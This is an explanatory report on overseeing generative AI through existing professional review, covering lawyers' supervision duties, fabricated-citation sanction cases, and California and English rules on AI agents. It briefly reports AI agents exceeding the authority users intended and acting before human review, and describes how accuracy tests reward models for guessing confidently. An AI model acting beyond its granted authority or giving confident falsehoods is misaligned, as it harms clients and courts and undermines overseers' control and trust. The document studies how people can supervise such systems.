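# Using existing professional review to oversee generative AI: staff supervision, compliance approval and code review

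## What professional review does, and why it is proposed for AI

In professional review, one person checks another's work before clients, courts or users rely on it. Law firms, securities firms and software teams each practise a form of it, mostly under rules older than generative AI, the software that produces text, code and images on request. Many regulators and professional bodies now want people to apply the same practices to AI output, checking it roughly as they would check a junior colleague's work.

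Suppose a junior lawyer brings a partner a thirty-page brief that cites forty cases and is due in eight hours, and mentions that she drafted it with an AI system. The partner usually reviews this lawyer's drafts by reading the argument, checking the two or three cases it depends on, and trusting most of the rest, because the junior lawyer has never brought her a case that did not exist. The practical question is whether the partner can still do that. She could check all forty cases, but then the AI would have saved the firm much less time than it seemed to. She could check only five, or ask the junior lawyer which cases she has read and decide how far to believe the answer.

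### Supervision, sign-off and peer review

Supervision is a continuing duty to direct another person's work, check enough of it and answer for it, and the partner owes it to the associate as her senior. *Effective supervision*, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's (SRA's) guidance for law firms in England and Wales, says that how much checking is enough depends on the harm bad work would do to the client, how much judgement the work takes and the worker's experience. For high-risk work, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. For low-risk, standardised work, the SRA accepts sampling, which means checking only a selection of items, provided the selection includes work that the junior did not ask the supervisor to look at. The SRA also warns that supervision becomes infrequent and reactive when the span of supervision, meaning the number of people or amount of work that one supervisor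 oversees, is too wide. The duty lasts throughout a matter. The supervisor answers for the result even when the person supervised has more experience, as in one of the SRA's illustrations, where a solicitor three years into practice oversees an unlicensed colleague with twenty years' experience.

Sign-off, or approval, is a narrower task in which a named person records a decision that a piece of work may be used or sent. That person gives it once, when the work is released, and is accountable for releasing it. Some firms have told the SRA that they file no court document without sign-off from a partner or senior solicitor. In American securities firms, a registered supervisor called a principal gives the equivalent approval.

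Peer review is a check by a colleague of similar standing who did not do the work. The SRA recommends it to senior lawyers facing novel or complex questions, but it is routine in programming, where a developer submits a proposed change (a pull request) and colleagues read it before it joins the product. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which reviewers comment on particular lines, the author answers and revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. The purposes it lists include finding defects, spreading knowledge of the code and giving the team shared ownership of it. The reviewer normally has no authority over the author and does not take over the work, so the author and team remain responsible for it.

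In practice these forms of review overlap. When a developer approves a pull request, the approval serves as both peer review and sign-off. Law and finance have a responsible professional, a licensed or designated person who answers for the work, whoever or whatever produced it, but software teams usually have nobody with that formal status.

### Finding errors and fixing responsibility

Professional review finds errors before they do harm and establishes in advance who is responsible for any it misses. In principle these two functions support each other, since a person responsible for a legal brief has a reason to read it. But a review scheme can make clear who is responsible without finding any errors.

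In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm of more than 900 lawyers, filed an emergency motion with false citations in a New York bankruptcy court. Andrew Dietderich, a partner, apologised to the judge within two days of learning of them, in a letter that Joe Patrice quotes in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). The firm had AI policies and compulsory training, but the people who prepared the motion did not follow the policies. A separate review of citations missed both the AI's errors and others that people had apparently made by hand. The motion and its companion papers needed roughly 40 corrections. Boies Schiller Flexner, a rival firm in the case, spotted the problem, according to the Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). By the time of the apology the papers had been before the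 court for ten days, as Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) records. Responsibility worked about as well as it can, since a named partner promptly admitted the errors and the firm filed a corrected version, but the firm's own review had completely failed to find them.

Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 over briefs full of errors. One had used ChatGPT to help write the briefs, and the other three had signed off without checking them. Those three were fined for signing, but their signatures did not protect the client. The same habit exists in programming, where a developer told Newman and colleagues that authors in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review". The SRA calls having supervision arrangements "necessary but not sufficient", though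 it chiefly had human juniors in mind.

Court sanctions are an imperfect measure of professional review because they show only who was penalized for errors that reached the court. When a partner catches a false citation before filing, there is no public record of it.

### Why AI output can be fluent and false

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code or images in response to instructions. The systems that draft briefs are large language models, which learn statistical patterns from a huge body of text and then build an answer piece by piece. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training rewards a plausible continuation of the text. That continuation may be false, and when the patterns give the model no reliable basis for an answer, the most likely continuation is still a confident sentence.

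Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's rate of false output must be at least about twice its error rate on a hypothetical yes-or-no test of whether statements are valid. Half the test statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model's own probabilities are used to sort them. The exact bound subtracts two corrections, both small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows rules that let them sort good spelling from bad. No such rule gives a stranger's birthday, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no mistakes.

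None of this makes falsehood inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and developers do use later rounds of training to teach models to admit uncertainty. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores tunes it to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues wrote in the *Nature* version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that the problem persists in the most advanced models.

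The models have still improved a good deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, scores models from −100 to 100. False answers lose points, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In 2025 the best model scored 4.8; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now leads with 44. Yet Artificial Analysis reports that the model with the most correct answers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answers 67% of the questions correctly and gets the rest wrong or leaves them unanswered.

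A confident falsehood of this sort is commonly called a hallucination. The form that troubles courts most is the fabricated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist or does not contain what the writer claims. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such filings, told AFP in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations all follow the same format, so a model easily produces a convincing one, and only looking it up will show whether the case exists. The partner therefore cannot judge the associate's forty citations by their neatness, which may even mislead her. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, warns in its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the confident tone of AI output encourages people to rely on it. Automation bias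 is the wider tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves.

An AI agent is a generative AI system that carries out several steps and acts through other software, rather than only drafting. The State Bar's examples include preparing responses to an opponent's requests for evidence and handling the intake of new clients. An agent can send an email or file a document containing a false statement before anyone has read it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities firms, adds in *GenAI* that agents may exceed the authority the user meant to give them, and that people may struggle to trace how a long series of steps led to its outcome.

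### Who is there to check

How many people can catch an error depends on how AI enters the work. In the opening case, an associate uses AI and a partner reviews the work, so two people can catch an error before it reaches the court. At least one of them should have read the cases, and the partner supervises the associate the same way whatever tool the associate used.

Professionals often use AI directly, and unless they arrange a second reader, they are both author and checker. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) covers a New York trademark dispute in which a defence lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. A Louisiana lawyer in the AFP report had a second reader, a law clerk who caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked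 Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that the cited rulings did not contain or did not support.

An AI agent can also do the work while a person oversees it, either by approving important steps before the agent takes them or by monitoring it as it works and intervening if necessary. The State Bar of California requires approval for court work. A lawyer must review every document before it goes to the court and may not let an agent file on its own. FINRA leaves firms to consider at what points a person should be involved. A person who only monitors an agent may have to answer for actions she learned of after the agent took them.

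### The case for using what already exists

EDRM's *The Future Is Now* (2025), an article for trial lawyers and judges, proposes that the legal profession verify everything AI produces, just as it has always verified the work of paralegals and young associates.

A good argument for this approach is that the duties are already in force and apply whatever tool is used. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, so a securities firm that adopts generative AI must still have a reasonable supervisory system, keep proper records and deal fairly. In the trademark case, Judge Failla held, without needing a statute about AI, that the lawyer would have broken the rules even on his own version of events, because he submitted cases he had not read.

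Professional review also provides a person to hold accountable. *COPRAC's AI warning highlights legal industry's accountability gap*, published in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, argues that apprenticeship and licensing tie responsibility to a named professional, and that AI drafting lacks only an explicit step at which a licensed lawyer approves the output. Firms already keep the emails, file notes and time records that show supervision took place, and FINRA suggests that they might also log prompts and outputs and record which model version they used. Courts already impose sanctions. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit recently fined two lawyers $15,000 each for filings with more than two dozen fake citations and factual misstatements. Experienced reviewers are also already in place, and a partner who has spent twenty years reading briefs can recognise a weak argument whether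 a person or an AI wrote it.

The argument for applying existing review duties to AI is most persuasive about responsibility. If those duties lapsed whenever software did the drafting, every careless lawyer would have an excuse, and judges have been right to reject it. The argument is weaker on finding errors, because requiring people to check a new kind of output does not mean their usual way of checking will work on it. Regulators partly acknowledge this for AI agents. FINRA thinks agents may need their own supervisory processes, and the State Bar of California wants lawyers to tighten their controls as a system's autonomy grows.

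### What review of human work relies on

The customary way of checking is partial. The partner reads a fraction of the associate's work closely and infers the quality of the rest, and that inference leans on facts about human workers that firms have seldom had to think about:

- Human speed limits the output. An associate can write only so many pages in a week, so a firm can set a supervisor's span largely by counting heads.
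- The worker can explain the work. The SRA expects supervision always to include direct discussion, and a partner who asks why a case is in the brief expects to hear the reason the associate put it there.
- The worker has a track record. The SRA would have supervisors check a higher proportion of a trainee's work than of a proven colleague's, and a developer told Newman and colleagues that reviewers used to go easier on authors whose code typically worked.
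- The worker learns and bears consequences. A correction this month should prevent the same mistake next month, and an associate who invents a case may lose her job.
- Errors differ between workers. One associate's misreading mostly stays in her own files. The exception is a shared error, one fault that appears in many pieces of work because they come from the same source, such as one model or template. In a fictional SRA case six paralegals relied on a single outdated template for advice on leases, and nobody noticed for over five years.
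- The worker escalates when in doubt. Escalation means passing an unusual or doubtful matter up to the supervisor before going on, and it lets the supervisor spend her limited time on the files that most need it.

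## Supervising junior staff in law, and whether the duty covers AI

In the United States, a law partner's supervision of junior staff is governed by two of the American Bar Association (ABA)'s Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with their own changes. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyers, such as paralegals, secretaries and outside contractors. Under both rules, the partner must make reasonable efforts but does not have to guarantee that the work is right. She is responsible for a junior's misconduct only in certain circumstances.

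### What the American rules ask of a supervisor

*Good Help*, a column by Fucile for lawyers in Washington State, divides the state's Rule 5.3, which closely follows the ABA's version, into three parts. Part (a) requires the people who run the firm to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place, such as training, that give reasonable assurance that nonlawyers will act compatibly with the lawyers' duties. Part (b) requires a lawyer who directly supervises an assistant to make reasonable efforts with that particular person.

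Under part (c), a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's conduct if she ordered it, or if she knew exactly what it was and ratified it. A partner or direct supervisor is also responsible if she learned of the conduct in time to prevent or limit the harm and took no reasonable action. Rule 5.1 sets parallel duties towards junior lawyers.

Fucile's cases show how these parts work. In 2001 a federal court in Washington disqualified an entire firm because its lawyers had never told a paralegal what to do if he came across the other side's privileged emails. He had viewed 972 of them and moved them into the firm's case database. In 2004 a lawyer was disbarred because she discovered that her office manager was overbilling clients and let it continue. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court disciplined a sole practitioner who had left his trust accounting entirely to an assistant and did not know that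 the assistant was running a cheque-kiting scheme through the trust account. A lawyer can therefore break the duty to supervise without being responsible, under part (c), for what the assistant did.

### How much supervision the SRA expects

In England and Wales, a solicitor remains accountable for work that others do under her supervision. Unlike part (c), the SRA's code does not make this accountability depend on what she ordered or knew. In June 2026 the SRA rewrote its guidance on how closely solicitors have to supervise, expanding it from nine pages to 24, as Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports.

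A firm starts with the risk in the work. The SRA wants firms to consider the potential harm, the judgement involved, the worker's experience and workload, how vulnerable the clients are, what other help is available, and how much time the supervisor has left after her own cases. The same factors determine how many juniors one person can supervise. The SRA sets no maximum, so a firm has to work out its own figure and be able to defend it.

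The supervisor then decides how much to read, and when. She should see enough of a junior's work to notice patterns that would not show in any single item. She checks whether the legal content is accurate and meets the client's need, whether the junior followed the firm's policies, whether there is an ethical problem, and whether the file is in order. For simple advice or a simple transaction, seeing the finished product may be enough. In more complex work, she needs to follow the matter as it progresses. Regulators of AI agents now face the same choice between checking the finished product and checking the steps.

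The SRA wants samples to include work that juniors have not flagged. Juniors raise only the problems they notice. However, sampling does not make up for having too few supervisors. In one of the SRA's fictional examples, a firm handles a large volume of high-risk cases, including legal aid cases, and checks only a few because it thinks reading every file is unrealistic. The SRA does not accept this reason. If a firm's business model depends on juniors doing high-risk work, the firm should provide enough supervisors for it.

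Firms also need to plan for escalation. Firms have told the SRA that they agree at the outset what needs approval, and that they list the documents a junior must always discuss in draft, such as novel advice or messages to clients about costs. Firms should record which arrangements they chose and why, as well as keeping the usual evidence that supervision took place, but they don't need to record every informal conversation about a draft.

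Two more fictional examples show supervision that is mainly nominal. In the first, 12 paralegals at a consumer claims firm follow a process map for each new claim. Some consider defendants' replies or ask for advice. Others follow the steps whatever the replies contain, and the firm sends identical letters that ignore information it already has. The supervisor is a lawyer with four years' experience in criminal litigation who works three days a week and has other duties. He can see the list of files but discusses a case with the team only if someone asks him a question.

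The tribunal in the story fines the firm £30,000. The firm hires three more full-time lawyers to direct and supervise the team, retrains the paralegals on when to escalate, and has the supervisors pick live files at random from every case handler each month.

In the other example, a solicitor with a full caseload of her own supervises 10 paralegals doing high-volume work and checks their work only every few months. The SRA would not consider this effective supervision. Both examples are hypothetical, so they show what the regulator would reject but not how many errors better supervision would have caught.

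### Mazur: doing a task and being responsible for it

The SRA rewrote the guidance because of *Mazur*, which the Court of Appeal decided in March 2026. English law reserves certain legal work, including "the conduct of litigation", to authorised people such as solicitors. The SRA had previously said that unauthorised staff could only support an authorised lawyer who was conducting the case. That was awkward for firms whose paralegals routinely issued and served documents.

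The Court of Appeal distinguished doing a task from being responsible for it. A paralegal may perform any task within the conduct of litigation, such as sending the claim form to the court, if she does it for and on behalf of a solicitor or other authorised person. The authorised person keeps the responsibility and therefore, in law, carries on the litigation.

The SRA expects a solicitor who keeps responsibility for work to be able to show that she directed the progress of each matter, not just that her name was on the file. She can direct matters by giving instructions case by case, or by designing a standard process that sends anything non-standard to her.

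The SRA's model of supervision is a firm that handles low-value road accident claims. Its solicitor writes every precedent and process, meets the team's supervisors weekly, and reviews data on caseloads, complaints and audit scores. Her staff draft letters to medical experts and summarise the experts' reports. The solicitor herself decides whether a report is adequate and whether it helps the claim. If staff start to make the substantive decisions, set the strategy or deal with the court as though the case were theirs, the SRA may take action against them as well as against the solicitor or the firm.

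### The argument for treating AI as an assistant

The argument for extending these duties to AI is that lawyers must supervise the help they get from nonlawyers, and AI provides such help, so lawyers must supervise AI. People who make this argument usually add that lawyers should supervise AI the way they supervise staff.

Supporters can defend the first premise by citing the ABA's 2012 change to the title of Rule 5.3, from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance". In *Synthetic Thought*, a student note in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, Lawrence (2025) accepts that nobody made the change with AI in mind, but argues that it brings non-human help within the rule. He notes that the ABA itself took that view in 2019.

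In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its first general opinion on generative AI, the ABA's ethics committee advised that managers should set clear policies on the use of AI, and that supervisors should make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff keep to their professional duties when they use it. This is mainly a duty to supervise the people who use AI, so it gives limited support to the argument that the duty covers AI itself. The Florida Bar came closer to that position in Opinion 24-1 (2024). It acknowledged that its rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person, but advised lawyers to treat the standards for such assistants as a guide to using AI.

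The SRA's supervision guidance has a two-paragraph section on AI. Under it, firms should consider what effective supervision of AI-generated work looks like in practice, people must review the output, and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. The SRA evidently thinks the duty to supervise covers AI, but it leaves firms to work out what that means. Its guidance on supervising human staff is more detailed and covers, for example, how often to pull a file for review.

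### Testing the premises

The title is weak evidence that the rule covers AI. Fucile explains that the ABA changed the word to clarify that the rule covers independent contractors as well as employees. In his view, both versions plainly concern human beings. The body of the rule supports him, since it refers to "the person's conduct" and to the firm in which "the person is employed". Washington never adopted the new title, and it would be odd if a lawyer's duties regarding the same software differed between states because of one noun. The 2012 amendment may still have some bearing on the company that supplies an AI system, since that company is an outside contractor in the ordinary sense.

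Whether AI gives "assistance" depends on what it does. Lawrence observes that an encyclopedia also assists a lawyer, but nobody supervises it because it does not act on its own. He concludes that autonomy is what matters. By that test, a system that answers a research question is close to an encyclopedia, though it can be wrong in ways an encyclopedia seldom is. An AI agent that searches the firm's files, chooses which documents matter and writes to the other side is much closer to a paralegal.

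The usual objection to extending the duty to AI is that AI has no legal personality, owes nobody a duty and cannot be disciplined. Part of this objection is weak, because a bar cannot disbar a paralegal either, and Rule 5.3 puts the duty on the lawyer instead. But a paralegal's firm can dismiss her, the SRA can in some circumstances take action against her, and courts in Washington have held nonlawyers who gave legal advice to a lawyer's standard of care. Supervision works partly because these consequences give junior staff their own reasons to be careful, and none of them applies to software.

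Fucile therefore treats AI as a tool, like cloud storage or a smart speaker. He says the rules on competence and confidentiality require a lawyer to protect the client's secrets and to understand the tool well enough to use it properly. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly treat verifying AI-assisted work as part of the duty of diligence.

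The claim that lawyers should supervise AI *as they supervise staff* is the hardest to defend. It does not follow from the premises, because a duty can apply to something new and still require different behaviour. Several of the SRA's risk factors apply easily to AI, since a wrongly argued deportation case harms the client just as badly whoever drafted it. Others are harder to apply, such as "experience" when the developer replaced the model last month, or span of supervision when one agent can produce more in a night than ten paralegals can in a week.

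Lawrence goes further and doubts that a lawyer can supervise AI as she would a paralegal at all. He compares supervising AI to rolling dice and then checking the result. He relies partly on a 2023 Stanford study in which leading models gave false answers to between 69% and 88% of legal queries, but models have improved so much since then that the dice comparison now overstates the problem. His other argument, which has held up better, is that a supervisor who finds a paralegal's mistake can ask how it happened and correct the misunderstanding, whereas a lawyer may never learn why an opaque system made an error.

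### What difference the label makes

Suppose a firm's agent emails an opponent overnight with a false statement about the client's finances, and the partner discovers it in the morning. If the agent counts as an assistant, part (c) of Rule 5.3 gives her some protection. She did not order the statement or know about it, so she is not responsible under that part if she corrects it promptly. A disciplinary body would still ask whether she and the firm made reasonable efforts when they set the system up. If the agent counts as a tool, she herself sent a false email using software, and the only question is whether she used the software competently.

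As the rules are worded, treating AI as an assistant may be more lenient on the lawyer than treating it as a tool. People who urge lawyers to supervise AI like a junior generally mean to be strict, but they may be giving lawyers an excuse they would not have if AI were treated as a tool.

The amount of checking expected also depends on which duty applies. Under the SRA's approach, a supervisor may sample a proven paralegal's routine work. There is no settled practice of sampling an AI tool's output under the duty of competence, and California's first attempt to write one down required lawyers to verify all the output they used for a client. An organisation that promises to check AI "like a junior's work" has therefore promised to read some of the output, but not necessarily all of it.

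Whether AI counts as staff or as a tool also matters to lawyers who work alone. The SRA does not expect a sole practitioner without staff to arrange supervision of her own work. If AI counts as staff, she becomes a supervisor when she starts using a chatbot, and would presumably have to think about risk, escalation and records. If it counts as a tool, she only has to use it competently.

The two readings lead to the same result for work that lawyers cannot delegate to anyone. The ABA has advised that when a new client calls, trained nonlawyers can collect the information for a conflict check and answer general questions about fees, but that lawyers must understand the client's objectives and answer specific legal questions. A firm that uses an AI agent for client intake has to reserve roughly the same tasks for lawyers.

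California combines the readings. A footnote in the State Bar's 2026 Practical Guidance, submitted to the trustees in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), says that the guidance generally uses "supervise" in its ordinary sense, without reference to the rules on supervising staff, and that the duty of competence "requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". A California lawyer must therefore supervise the agent as part of her own duty of competence. This seems the better answer because it requires her to pay attention to what the system is doing without applying Rule 5.3's limits on responsibility for another person's acts.

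### Mazur and an AI system that files a document

*Mazur* concerned human staff, but it is natural to try applying its distinction to AI. Suppose a firm gives an AI agent the papers on an unpaid invoice. The agent works out what the client is owed, drafts the claim, fills in the form and issues it through the court's online system.

According to the SRA's summary of the cases, gathering evidence, giving advice connected with the proceedings and even signing a statement of truth probably fall outside the conduct of litigation, which is the reserved activity. Issuing the claim falls inside it. The agent therefore does all but the last step outside the reserved activity, and a wrong sum or an invented legal argument would have come from those earlier steps. A firm that checks only the reserved step would have to read the whole document at that point for the check to be useful.

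If the solicitor reads the claim, approves it and then has the agent send it, *Mazur* raises no difficulty. She has directed the matter, and sending the claim is close to the clerical work that the courts exclude from the definition of conducting litigation, such as a postal worker delivering a claim form.

The case is harder if the solicitor designs a process in which the agent issues routine claims without asking her and refers unusual ones to her. The SRA accepts that paralegals may need less control on routine tasks, so such a process can be lawful for them. One obstacle for an AI agent is that the court's ruling covers what an unauthorised person may do, and an agent is not a person. Treating the agent as a tool avoids this obstacle, because the solicitor is then using the agent to issue the claim herself.

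The second obstacle remains on either reading. The process keeps her in control only if the agent recognises when a claim is unusual. In the SRA's example, some of the 12 paralegals followed their steps without recognising unusual claims, and the regulator held the firm at fault for letting this continue. A solicitor who relies on an agent in the same role would need evidence that it stops and asks about unusual claims, and would still have to look at claims it had passed as ordinary.

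Finally, an AI agent might decide which debts to pursue, what to plead and whether to settle. A paralegal who did this would have taken over the litigation, and *Mazur* would not protect the arrangement. It should not protect the same arrangement with an agent, even if the solicitor is willing to accept all the blame afterwards, because the court's distinction depends on an authorised person directing the case. The SRA would also have fewer people to act against than it would with a paralegal, since it could pursue only the solicitor and the firm.

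California is stricter about the middle case because it bans autonomous filing even for routine claims. This gives up some efficiency, but lawyers can follow the rule without analysing what "direction" means.

### California's attempts to write the duty down

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider adding its 2023 guidance on generative AI to the comments on the professional conduct rules, and to consider agentic tools as well. The State Bar's ethics committee proposed amending the comments to six existing rules, including California's versions of 5.1 and 5.3, rather than creating a separate rule for AI. The first draft, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was open for comment until 4 May.

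Its most demanding sentence, in the comment on competence, would have required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawSites (2026), which covers legal technology, pointed out that the sentence made no exception for routine or low-stakes work. Read literally, it covers an AI-written covering letter as well as a brief.

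The supervision amendments were milder. The amendment to Rule 5.1 would have managers make reasonable efforts to establish procedures for the use of AI, and the amendment to Rule 5.3 would have lawyers instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants in using it. Both deal with people who use AI but don't describe how a lawyer supervises the system itself.

The draft also did not mention agents, although the court had asked about them. LawSites thought the duties to verify and supervise covered them by implication. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, thought relying on implication was the problem. An agent may search, choose sources, revise its plan and write several drafts before the lawyer sees anything. If "any output" means only the final document, she may miss an error made in an earlier step, but if it means every step, she has to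 redo the work and the agent saves her no effort. He also asked who the supervising lawyer is when a system runs overnight.

Stephens works for Steno, which sells services to law firms, so he has a reason to prefer rules that make agents worth buying. The dilemma he describes is also less stark than he suggests. The SRA already tells supervisors to look at the finished product in simple matters and to follow the course of complex ones, and a lawyer can inspect a few points in an agent's work without retracing all of it. But he is right that the draft did not tell lawyers which points to inspect. By the time his article appeared on 2 July, the committee had already replaced the sentence he criticized.

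The California State Bar's most specific statements about AI agents are in its Practical Guidance, not in the rules it is amending. Its trustees approved an updated version of the guidance, with a section on agentic AI, in May 2026. Under that section, lawyers must know how far a system can act without a prompt and what data it can reach. They must not let it make substantive legal determinations or give legal advice without meaningful supervision and review. Mohebbi and Brewer present this as an explanation of existing duties, and the guidance has a weaker legal status than the rules.

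The State Bar of California's second notice of *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drops the proposed requirement that lawyers verify "any output". Lawyers would instead exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs. Their only express duty to verify would cover legal authorities they cite to a court, a client or another party. The committee left the proposed amendments to Rules 5.1 and 5.3 unchanged. It approved this second draft on 12 June, and comments closed on 6 August.

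Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes this as broadening the competence requirements. They do cover more, including choosing a tool and deciding what to tell it, but they are less exact about what the lawyer has to do. A lawyer either checked an output or did not, but "professional judgment" lets her decide that a formatting change needs no check, which makes the second draft easier to obey and will make it harder to enforce.

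Jonathan Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer who supported the second draft overall, objected to the phrase "all aspects". He argues in his *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* (2026) that it could require a lawyer to reconstruct hidden computations that nobody can meaningfully inspect, but that reading it to cover only the final product would be too weak for a risky autonomous system. He would limit the duty to *material* aspects, expressly including any recommendations, decisions or actions of the system. The amount of review would depend on how autonomous the system is, how traceable its sources are, whether the result goes outside the firm, and how serious the consequences of an error would be.

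Morris also noticed the gap in the supervision amendments. For agents with continuing access to a firm's files, he suggests limits on what they may do, human approval before any filing, advice or irreversible act, and an escalation procedure. His proposal is close to the SRA's approach to paralegals, with access controls added. It would be more useful to a firm than either of the committee's drafts, though lawyers would disagree about what "material" means.

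While the committee was revising, the legislature passed Senate Bill 574. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) distinguishes two duties to verify. A lawyer who uses generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors in any material she uses. Separately, a lawyer responsible for a court filing must personally verify every citation in it, whether or not AI supplied it. Benesch's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) adds that law firms will be jointly responsible for their lawyers' sanctionable violations.

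| California text | Checking AI output | Supervision | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft comments, March 2026 | Review and verify any output used for a client | Managers set procedures; lawyers instruct and supervise staff who use AI | No mention |
| Practical Guidance, May 2026 | Review, verify and correct outputs | Policies, training, and stronger oversight as autonomy grows | No autonomous filing or communication with a court |
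| Second draft comments, June 2026 | Judgment over all aspects of use; verify cited authorities | Same as first draft | No specific controls |
| SB 574, in force January 2027 | Reasonable steps to verify; personal check of every citation filed in court | Firms share responsibility for sanctionable violations | No delegation of "the practice of law" to generative AI |

The citation duty also changes how lawyers supervise people. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) argues that the better reading is that the responsible lawyer cannot rely solely on someone else's check, even when an associate or paralegal did the research. On that reading, the partner with forty cases in her associate's brief could no longer read two or three and trust the rest unless another lawyer responsible for the filing had verified them all. The legislature has decided that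 the old practice of supervision is inadequate for citations, whoever does the drafting, rather than extending it to AI.

The ban on delegation is less clear. The statute defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law", and Mondaq reads it as permitting AI to help with research, drafting and document review while lawyers make the legal judgements. On that reading, the statute resembles *Mazur*, in which the English court allows a solicitor to delegate tasks so long as she keeps responsibility. California probably allows the tasks too, although it forbids "delegation".

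The conduct rules are still unsettled. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another round of comment on the AI amendments, closing on 12 January 2027, eleven days after SB 574 takes effect. Any change to the rules would then need the state Supreme Court's approval. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar Association committee wants the ABA's Model Rules to include a national framework for AI. Firms would then not have to infer their duties from a 2012 change to a rule's title.

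## False citations in court as a test of supervision

Courts have dealt with false citations from AI since at least 2023. Their judgments are some of the best evidence of how supervision works in practice, because a judge can require lawyers to explain who wrote a document and who read it, details that firms rarely make public. In England this may happen at a Hamid hearing, named after a 2012 case, where judges examine whether lawyers have met their duties to the court.

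### A law centre that relied on its barrister

Frederick Ayinde took the London Borough of Haringey to court for not housing him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness application. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, drafted and signed the grounds of his claim. The grounds cited five cases that did not exist and described the council's power to house him as a duty.

Haringey Law Centre, a charity, had instructed the barrister. Its solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, supervised a paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain, who handled much of the correspondence. Dame Victoria Sharp's judgment in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) records that the law centre did not check citations from barristers, whom it relied on as specialists. Neither Amadigwe nor Hussain had imagined that a barrister would cite a nonexistent case.

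Hussain and Amadigwe had a second chance to catch the false citations in February 2025, when the council's solicitor told them he could not find the cases. They asked Forey for copies several times but never got any. She then drafted a reply to the council that called the errors "cosmetic", and asked one of them to review it because she was still learning. Amadigwe told Hussain to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send it.

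Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He also disallowed £5,000 of the law centre's own fees, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court*. At the Hamid hearing that followed, Sharp and a second judge referred Forey and Amadigwe to their regulators. Forey denied knowingly using AI. The judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or been untruthful in her denial, and that either could be contempt of court. They decided against contempt proceedings, partly because nobody had established how well her chambers had trained and supervised her. She said nobody checked her written work in the second half of her training, but her chambers disputed her account of its supervision.

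The judges cleared Hussain completely. She had passed every question to Amadigwe or Forey and done what Amadigwe told her.

The same hearing covered Hamad Al-Haroun's £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. Al-Haroun had researched the law himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor put the results into a witness statement without checking them. A judicial assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the rest were real but did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. The solicitor had sent the papers to Mrs Justice Dias, and one of the invented decisions was attributed to her. The court referred the solicitor to the SRA.

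### The supervising partner in Alabama

*Johnson v Dunn*, which a federal court in Alabama decided in July 2025, shows how a judge treated a supervising partner. Butler Snow, a large firm, was defending a former head of the state's prison system. William Cranford drafted two motions, and Matthew Reeves, a partner, added false citations from ChatGPT while reviewing the drafts. Neither Reeves nor William Lunsford, who led the practice group and whose name was on the motions, checked the citations.

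Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She did not accept that Lunsford could rely on his colleagues for citations in a motion that bore his name. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI.

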